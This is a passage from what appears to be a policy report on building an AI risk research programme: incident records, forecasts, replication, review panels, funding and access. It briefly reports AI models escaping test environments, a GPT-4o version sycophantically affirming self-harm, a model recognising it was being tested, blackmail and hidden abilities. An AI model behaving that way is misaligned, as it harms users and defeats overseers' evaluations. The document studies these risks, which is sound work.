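Experiments can only test for problems that someone has thought of. Keeping records of what goes wrong can reveal the others, as happened with the breach of Hugging Face. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a study of the Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that talk of emotional dependence on the chatbot had risen sharply almost six months before major news outlets reported on it. The forum was public, but apparently nobody had the job of monitoring it.

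Most incidents reach the public through journalists, victims or a company's own announcement. This produces a list of dramatic cases without a count of the times nothing happened. Suppose one company has 3 escapes from test environments in 1,000 long runs, and another has 30 in 100,000. If both published only their incidents, the second would look ten times worse, even though its rate is a tenth of the first's.

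A useful record of AI accidents and near misses would need the same facts about each event: which version of the model was running, what tools it had, what people had asked it to do, who noticed the problem and how long that took. It would also need the total number of similar runs. None of this is technically difficult or very expensive, but companies hold the information and have little reason to publish it if their competitors don't. A shared system would have to protect companies that report honestly or require all of them to report.

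### Forecasts that someone scores

In a companion study, specialists and superforecasters predicted the biology trial's results before it ended. They expected 12% of the beginners in the internet group and 27% of those in the AI group to complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. AI made no visible difference, though the forecasters had expected it to more than double the completion rate.

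Adding forecasts to a large study costs very little. They show whether the result would have surprised informed people, and over many studies they show whose judgement deserves trust. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. A single score proves little, so forecasters are better judged by their average over fifty or a hundred events.

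The forecasts that matter most concern events decades away, so researchers have to find earlier events on which the concerned and the sceptical disagree. UK AISI's plan to predict a new model's abilities before testing it would produce such forecasts every few months, but scoring them requires adequate measurements. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that between mid-2028 and mid-2031 AI would become able to complete tasks that take a person a working month. If the best model could complete tasks of about 16 hours in May 2026, and that length keeps doubling as quickly as it has recently, AI will reach a working month in 2027, but METR could not confirm this with its present set of tasks.

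### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Laboratory tests can overstate or understate the risks of AI. Written biology tests seem to exaggerate how much AI can help a beginner. But OpenAI's tests in April 2025 failed to detect that a new version of GPT-4o was too eager to agree with users, and it later affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

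Models are harder to evaluate when they recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was probably in a test. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of the model's real intentions. Researchers can remove the clues that give a test away, but more capable models may find subtler ones.

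Surveys about how useful AI is don't settle the matter either. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, their median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

The most direct way to find out how well tests predict real behaviour is to compare their predictions with what models do after release. Before releasing a model, a company would record how often it expects the model to give dangerous advice, invent a source or exceed its instructions. After release, independent researchers would check a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed. If a test predicted 1 failure in 1,000 and the sample contained 5 in 1,000, researchers would know how far to correct that test's results next time. After 20 or 30 releases, they would know which tests predicted behaviour well enough to be worth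 running.

Researchers would need very large samples to find rare failures. If a problem occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no cases. Researchers would have to use both random samples and searches for suspicious conversations, and keep the two separate when they estimate rates. Releasing a model in stages would also help, just as drug companies test a new medicine on a few people before offering it to many.

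### Institutions and incentives

If companies could have prevented many incidents with methods they already had, researchers would need to find out why they didn't. The staff may not have known about the problem, or they may have known and lost an argument about the release date. These explanations call for different remedies, and experiments on models can't distinguish between them.

Some of this research is simple counting. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues mention that some AI companies have revised their safety rules after a model crossed a limit set in those rules. A researcher could list every published limit, record when a model crossed it, and check whether the company then added protection, delayed the release or moved the limit. There are still few cases, but they are public, so researchers don't need permission to study them.

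Answering other questions requires access to people. Researchers could interview current and former staff in confidence about release decisions, or compare what companies do before and after a law takes effect. Laws that start on different dates in different places are particularly useful, because researchers can compare companies already subject to them with companies that are not yet. UK AISI plans interviews, case studies and field observation, but mainly to learn how businesses and the public use AI, not how developers make decisions.

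This work needs few computers and no laboratories, so it would be among the cheapest parts of the programme. Climate funders gave 0.12% of research money to the social science of cutting emissions, and discovered late how little they knew about getting people to act. AI funders could make the same mistake by following a list of technical priorities.

### Independent replication

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found that none of ten AI safety papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even allowing for chance, the true share of papers that cite such a test is probably below 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations properly, so the problem is that researchers rarely have anyone else to test their doubts, not that they hide them.

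Repeating tests can reveal whether the testing software affects the scores. When METR moved to different software and reran the same tasks, two of five models scored significantly lower. The differences were modest, but anyone comparing two models tested on different software could have mistaken them for a real change in ability.

Replication needs dedicated funding because researchers gain more prestige from new results than from checking old ones. It also needs the original model, code and data, and secrecy does the most damage by withholding them. UK AISI does not publish all its methods because it considers its work too sensitive, and METR's report on Anthropic lacked its most important evidence. In such cases, a second team with the same access could repeat the work and publish only whether it reached the same result.

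### Standards of evidence

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what it asserts. To show that a model can blackmail someone, one well-documented case is enough. To show that it won't, researchers need many tests without a failure. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly:

3 ÷ n

300 clean tests rule out a failure rate above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. An agent that has passed 3,000 tests and carries out a million tasks a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both, which is often the weakest point.

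Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for the field, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. He wants it to make claims easy to inspect and challenge, not to certify that any system is safe. The evidence from the biology trial and METR's measurements suggests some more specific rules:

- *Register the plan.* Researchers should publish their main question and analysis before they see the results. Hong and colleagues did, so readers can see that they lowered the standard for successful virus production after the trial ended, though before they knew who was in which group.
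- *State what the study could have missed.* "No significant difference" means little unless readers know the smallest difference that the study had a good chance of detecting.
- *Describe the whole system.* A result should name the exact model version, the tools and instructions it had, and the number of attempts, including failed ones.
- *Give the result an expiry date.* A study of mid-2025 models should say which later changes would require someone to repeat it.
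- *Name anyone who could influence publication.* The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on the board that authorised its publication. Hong and colleagues disclosed this, and say that the funders had no authority over the design.
- *Repeat a result before relying on it.* An exploratory study can do without replication, but a claim that justifies releasing a powerful model should not.

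Stricter standards take time to meet, which matters most when a decision is imminent. Small teams would find the paperwork harder than large companies would. Researchers may also learn to fill in the forms without improving their work, which Navaie tries to limit with seven safeguards. He tested his scoring system on eight papers and reports an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect. This shows that people can apply the system consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right. Someone could test that by comparing the scores with the results of later replications.

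Voluntary adoption is unlikely to spread far. Navaie describes it as a coordination problem, since the first group to adopt strict rules will publish more slowly and report weaker-looking results than its rivals. Funders can remove that disadvantage by imposing the same rules on all their grantees. They could withhold the last part of a grant until the researchers publish their results, whatever those are. They could also reserve 5% of the roughly $330 million that clearly goes to AI risk research in 2026. That would provide $16.5 million for replication, enough to repeat about ten trials the size of Hong's.

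Journals and conferences could ask for a registered plan and a full description of the system before reviewing a paper, but much AI risk research never goes through them. The best time to set requirements for company studies is when the company wants something. A government deciding whether to buy an AI system, or an insurer deciding whether to cover it, could refuse to consider safety claims that no outsider had checked. Where details are dangerous or commercially sensitive, Navaie suggests four levels of disclosure, so that a company could show an approved reviewer what it can't publish. A regulator could then disregard any claim that no reviewer has seen.

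## Who would run the programme, pay for it and assess its results

No single body manages climate research. Governments pay for most of it, agencies and universities carry it out, and the IPCC reviews the results every few years. In AI risk research, donors provide most of the known funding and companies control much of what researchers want to study. Two new bodies review the evidence on AI, but neither can compel companies to supply it.

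### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC is a panel of 195 governments with a small secretariat in Geneva. It does no research of its own. Its authors read what other scientists have published and judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion. An assessment has four stages:

1. *Scoping.* Experts nominated by governments and observer organisations draft an outline, and the governments approve it.
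2. *Choosing authors.* Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. For the sixth assessment, which ended in 2023, it chose 721 authors and review editors from 2,858 nominees.
3. *Review.* Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments again on the final summary. The volume on physical science alone attracted more than 78,000 comments, and its authors had to answer each one.
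4. *Approval.* Government delegates go through the summary line by line until nobody objects. The authors are present and can refuse a change that contradicts the chapters underneath.

A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Special reports on single topics are faster, but the one on 1.5 °C of warming took almost three years from the governments' request to publication.

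The IPCC's own budget is only about 8 million Swiss francs ($10 million) a year, because it doesn't pay its authors. If each of the 721 authors gave a quarter of their time for three years, and a researcher cost $250,000 a year, their time would be worth $135 million, or $19 million a year over a seven-year cycle. The total of $29 million a year is still only 0.7% of the American climate research budget, because the IPCC reviews research that others have paid for.

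Line-by-line approval is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that agreement has become harder to reach as climate change has become more politicised.

### Two reviews of the evidence on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where governments backed a research review led by Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. About 30 countries and several international organisations nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but Bengio and his writers decide what to include. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The project does not appear to publish a budget.

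This arrangement is fast, and no government can veto a finding. But no law or treaty requires anyone to produce the next edition, and governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They must produce an annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and may add briefs on particular subjects. Like the IPCC, the panel reviews existing research.

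UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came from more than 2,600 candidates (*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. They reported holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, told the General Assembly in June that most members attended two or three meetings a week. He asked governments to pay for more meetings in person (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

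The request reflects how little money the panel has of its own. The resolution called for the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited donations. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund but doesn't list the amounts they gave. It names 21 people who supported the panel, only three of whom helped with editing and drafting.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
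|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of scientists, chosen for each assessment | Bengio and a team of writers, with over 100 experts contributing | 40 members, appointed for three years |
| Role of governments | Approve the outline and the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment | Appoint the members but don't approve the text |
| Time for a full report | Six to seven years | About a year | One year, with briefs in between |
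| Money | About $10 million a year, plus unpaid time | No published budget; Britain provides the secretariat | Existing UN resources and donations of unpublished size |

The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the UN panel's members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Ressa told the General Assembly that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The consensus rule makes the report hard to dismiss as alarmist, but a poor guide to the worst outcomes, about which experts agree least. The panel also has to cover much more than catastrophe, with seven working groups on subjects as different as agriculture, jobs and child safety. The resolution excludes military AI, so the preliminary report leaves out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

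Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in running the panel and nominating its experts, while rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on keeping technology companies at a distance, but the Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. One of them, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, who has no such job, also criticised apocalyptic language at the same event, so Barral's remark is not evidence of company influence. Still, the panel would be easier to trust if members had to withdraw from work on passages about their own employers. The founding resolution leaves such rules open.

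The United States objects to the panel altogether. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, its representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection of members opaque. The panel has no authority over AI and can only publish, but American companies develop many of the leading models, and their government's hostility gives them less reason to cooperate with it.

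### Reviewing a field that changes within months

METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown about sevenfold a year since 2023. A review with a six-year cycle would describe systems that nobody uses any more. An annual report can follow the trends but will usually be out of date on particular models.

The UN panel has shown that a formal body can work faster. It released a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, about two months after the event, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable systems, and doesn't predict a severe loss of control. It is an advance, unedited version, and the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

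The panel also can't demand records or question a company's staff. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the brief gives the same counts of agents and messages that METR had published in August. So the panel could do a quick review partly because OpenAI had already given other investigators access.

Some questions about AI change slowly, such as whether tests predict real behaviour or why companies fail to use safeguards they already have. A slower review with government approval could be worth the wait for these questions. Independent scientists could write the urgent briefs, and governments could formally approve only the few conclusions meant to lead to action.

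The panel's future is uncertain. Its next annual report is intended for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during the session that begins that September. Twenty-two countries have declared that AI must remain under human control. Guterres drew attention to a call for a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches particular levels of capability. Such an institution would need legal powers that neither review has.

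### A legal duty to do research

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 gave climate research in the United States a legal basis. According to the National Research Council, a 1978 law had failed to coordinate the agencies because each could, and often did, prepare its climate budget separately. The 1990 Act created a committee of senior officials that gives the agencies guidance each year before they request funding. The committee must also produce a research plan, an annual report and, at least every four years, an assessment of climate change and its effects.

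Congress gives the money directly to the agencies, not to the programme. The coordinating office had $8.1 million in fiscal 2020, about 0.3% of the research spending it coordinated. In 2022 it had three employees on loan from agencies and 25 contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

That structure largely determined what survived in 2025. Cancelling one contract was enough to disable the coordinating office, and dismissing its authors halted the next national assessment. The research was harder to stop, because Congress funds it through many separate agencies and rejected most of the proposed cuts for fiscal 2026.

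The legal duty still has some force. The first national assessment came out in 2000, so the second was due by 2004. When it didn't appear, an environmental group sued, and in 2007 a federal court ordered the government to comply. The assessment was published in 2009. The next one is due in 2027, and someone could sue again if it is late. But it is harder for a court to ensure that a report is good than to order one, and the Act doesn't guarantee a minimum budget.

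Work that rests only on a president's order has less protection. In 2022 President Biden ordered an assessment of the condition of nature in the United States. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and work reportedly stopped before the first full draft came out. Some of the researchers then considered publishing their findings independently.

The Super Intelligence Force, a new US government body that first met in October 2026, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told one official to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. If both projects depend on presidential authority alone, a later president could end them as quickly as they began.

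An AI research act could copy the 1990 Act's deadlines and spread the funding over several agencies, the arrangement that best protected climate research. It should give the assessment to a body whose authors the White House can't dismiss, such as the National Academies. It would also have to grant a right to examine privately owned AI systems. Climate scientists never needed such a right because nobody owns the atmosphere.

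### National institutes and a shared laboratory

National AI institutes are already doing part of the programme's work. They formed an international network in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Members have run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model in different languages or with different methods. These tests can show whether a result depends on who did the testing, and they spread skills to countries with no leading AI company.

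The institutes can work quickly and handle secret information, but most depend on companies' consent to test models before release. Their priorities also change with their governments. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few months later. The UN panel describes the existing international forums, including this network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

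Some researchers want to go further and build a shared laboratory like CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, discusses an international safety project of this kind, with more computing, engineering support and access to advanced models than a university could provide. The project would make its results available to every country. A shared laboratory could also keep secret test sets and an archive of retired models, so that individual institutes would not each need their own.

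There are serious objections:

- *It would still need the companies' models.* CERN's yearly budget is 0.2% of the $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026. A laboratory with that budget could not keep training models as powerful as theirs.
- *It could speed up the race.* If governments did give it enough money to train leading models, it would become another developer of the systems it was supposed to make safe.
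- *It could draw researchers away from the companies.* Ho and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Safety staff inside a company can sometimes influence a model before its release, but they would have less influence from outside it.
- *Access would create security problems.* Anyone able to copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could steal the model. Physicists from rival countries can share data on particles far more safely.
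- *It would take years.* CERN's members approved its present collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008.

These objections are strongest against a laboratory that trains its own leading models and much weaker against shared test sets, an archive and a common computing service. National institutes could start all three of these shared services without waiting for a treaty.

### Ways to pay

The four main sources of money differ in how much they could raise, how steady they would be and how much control they would give the payer.

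| Source | Size | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Easily $4 billion a year | Depends on annual votes | Good from companies, weaker from governments |
| A third of AI research budgets | Well over $4 billion | Follows company budgets | Poor if companies spend it themselves |
| A 1% tax on AI chips | About $3.6 billion | Follows AI investment | Good if an independent body spends it |
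| Pooled company money | Tens of millions so far | Poor while voluntary | Good if companies can't choose the projects |

Funding the programme from general taxation at $4 billion a year would cost about $12 per American, or 0.013% of GDP. Climate research has relied on taxes for decades, but the proposed American cuts show that this funding is insecure. Many governments also want their AI industries to grow and may not welcome research that supports slowing down.

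Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A fixed share would link safety spending to the development of more powerful AI. Assuming that half of Anthropic's operating expenses of just over $12 billion went on AI research and development, a third of that half would be about $2 billion. This is as much as the high estimate of what all donors and governments are giving in 2026.

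A company could satisfy such a rule on paper by relabelling product development as safety work, which an outside auditor would find hard to detect. The company would still choose the research questions and decide what to publish.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. A government could promise $100 million for a test that reliably reveals abilities a model is hiding, and pay only if someone produced one. These methods suit problems with a clear definition of success, which many of the most important AI questions lack.

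Revenue from a tax on AI chips would also grow with the industry. If half of the four companies' $725 billion went on AI chips, again an assumption, a 1% tax would raise $3.6 billion. A few firms sell most of these chips, so the tax would be fairly easy to collect, though buyers could move some data centres to countries without it. Revenue would fall if investment fell, but a fund could keep spending steadier by paying out the average of the last five years' receipts. The legislature would have to reserve the money for research, and could later reverse that decision.

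Companies have voluntarily pooled only small amounts of money. The Frontier Model Forum's fund appears to be winding down, and OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, is a more encouraging example. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have typically each provided half of its core funding, and neither chooses its studies. In the 1990s industry groups challenged research that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute commissioned a separate team to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. Carmakers had a reason to pay for research that regulators would believe, because regulators could restrict their products. AI companies have less reason to fund such research while few rules depend on its results.

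The best arrangement would be a compulsory levy on chips or large AI developers, spent by an independent institute. Companies could suggest questions but not select projects or block publication. Ordinary taxes should pay for long-running measurements, which most need steady funding. Donors could then concentrate on work that governments and companies would rather avoid.

### Access to models and records

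Researchers need different kinds of access for different questions:

- To find out how a model behaves, they need to send it a large number of questions without the company blocking their accounts.
- To find out whether training has only hidden a dangerous ability, they need to retrain a copy and see if the ability returns. This is called fine-tuning access.
- To find out why a model behaves as it does, they need "white-box" access to its weights and internal activity.
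- To find out how often something goes wrong, they need incident records, the total number of runs and a sample of real conversations.

Bengio and colleagues want regulators to make companies give outside auditors the second and third kinds of access from the start of a model's development, with the auditors working on the company's premises. Auditors who first see a finished model can't tell which stage of training caused a problem, and by then the company has a strong commercial reason to release it.

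In 2026 companies offered a lot of the first kind of access, such as the model credits promised to British researchers, and a little of the others. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, for a total of about 48 weeks of work, roughly one researcher's working year. Even after the longer visit, other outsiders couldn't check the conclusion, because Anthropic kept the most important evidence out of the published report.

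Companies do have reason to be cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI has since arrested, according to Hashim and Irwin. Researchers could inspect models in secure rooms on company premises, which would reduce the risk of theft because they wouldn't take copies away. But security concerns don't justify letting a company decide which findings are published. An independent reviewer could remove dangerous details and confirm that the conclusions still match the evidence.

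### An illustrative budget of $4 billion

The table below shows what a programme the size of the American climate effort could buy. All the quantities are assumptions, as are the unit costs marked "assumed". The costs of test tasks and trials are the previous section's estimates, which rest on their own assumptions.

| Work | Quantity per year | Unit cost | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks that take people a month | 1,000, in ten fields | $156,000 | 156 |
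| Public testing institutes | 4 | $150 million, as in Britain with its new money | 600 |
| Large trials with people | 10 | $38 million | 380 |
| Awards for experiments on models and for new safeguards | 700 | $1.5 million, as in AI Forge | 1,050 |
| Computing for universities | 8 packages | $50 million, the yearly value of Nvidia's British pledge | 400 |
| Outside researchers working inside AI companies | 500 | $500,000 (assumed) | 250 |
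| Incident records and investigations | 1 body | $140 million, about the budget of the US transport accident investigators | 140 |
| Checks on real conversations | 40 model releases | $2.5 million (assumed) | 100 |
| Social scientists studying institutions and incentives | 1,600 | $250,000 (assumed) | 400 |
| Scored forecasts | 200 studies | $100,000 (assumed) | 20 |
| Replication | 5% of the budget | – | 200 |
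| Training new researchers | 2,500 people | $60,000, the average BlueDot grant for a career change | 150 |
| Assessment and coordination | 1 panel and 1 office | $29 million and $8 million, as for the IPCC and the American climate office | 37 |
| Reserve for urgent questions | – | (assumed) | 117 |
| **Total** | | | **4,000** |

The $2.5 million for checking a model release would pay for people to read 100,000 conversations, at ten minutes each and $150 an hour. If they found no case of a particular failure, they could be 95% confident that its true rate was below about 3 in 100,000.

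Social scientists get 10% of the budget, about twice the share of climate research funding that went to the social science of cutting emissions. This is a deliberate choice, and someone who thinks the main obstacle is technical could halve the social scientists' share and use the money to pay for another 133 awards. The 500 researchers inside companies would together do about 500 times as much work as was done during the two visits of 2026. Only governments or the companies themselves could make these placements possible.

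The programme could not spend this much at once. At $500,000 per researcher, the institutes, the awards and the replication budget would pay for about 3,700 people. Adding the 500 people inside companies and the 1,600 social scientists brings the total to 5,800, but there were only 770 to 3,000 AI risk researchers in 2025. If the field keeps growing by 25% a year, it will take three to nine years from 2025 to reach 5,800, even if every existing researcher joins the programme. The 700 awards are also too many for now, since the Alignment Project's reviewers shortlisted only 101 proposals.

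A programme that started at $1 billion and grew by 25% a year would reach $4 billion in just over six years. Some parts could grow faster because they need few AI safety specialists. Ordinary biology laboratories could run the trials with beginners, professionals in other fields could write and time the test tasks, and universities already have many social scientists who study how companies and regulators behave.
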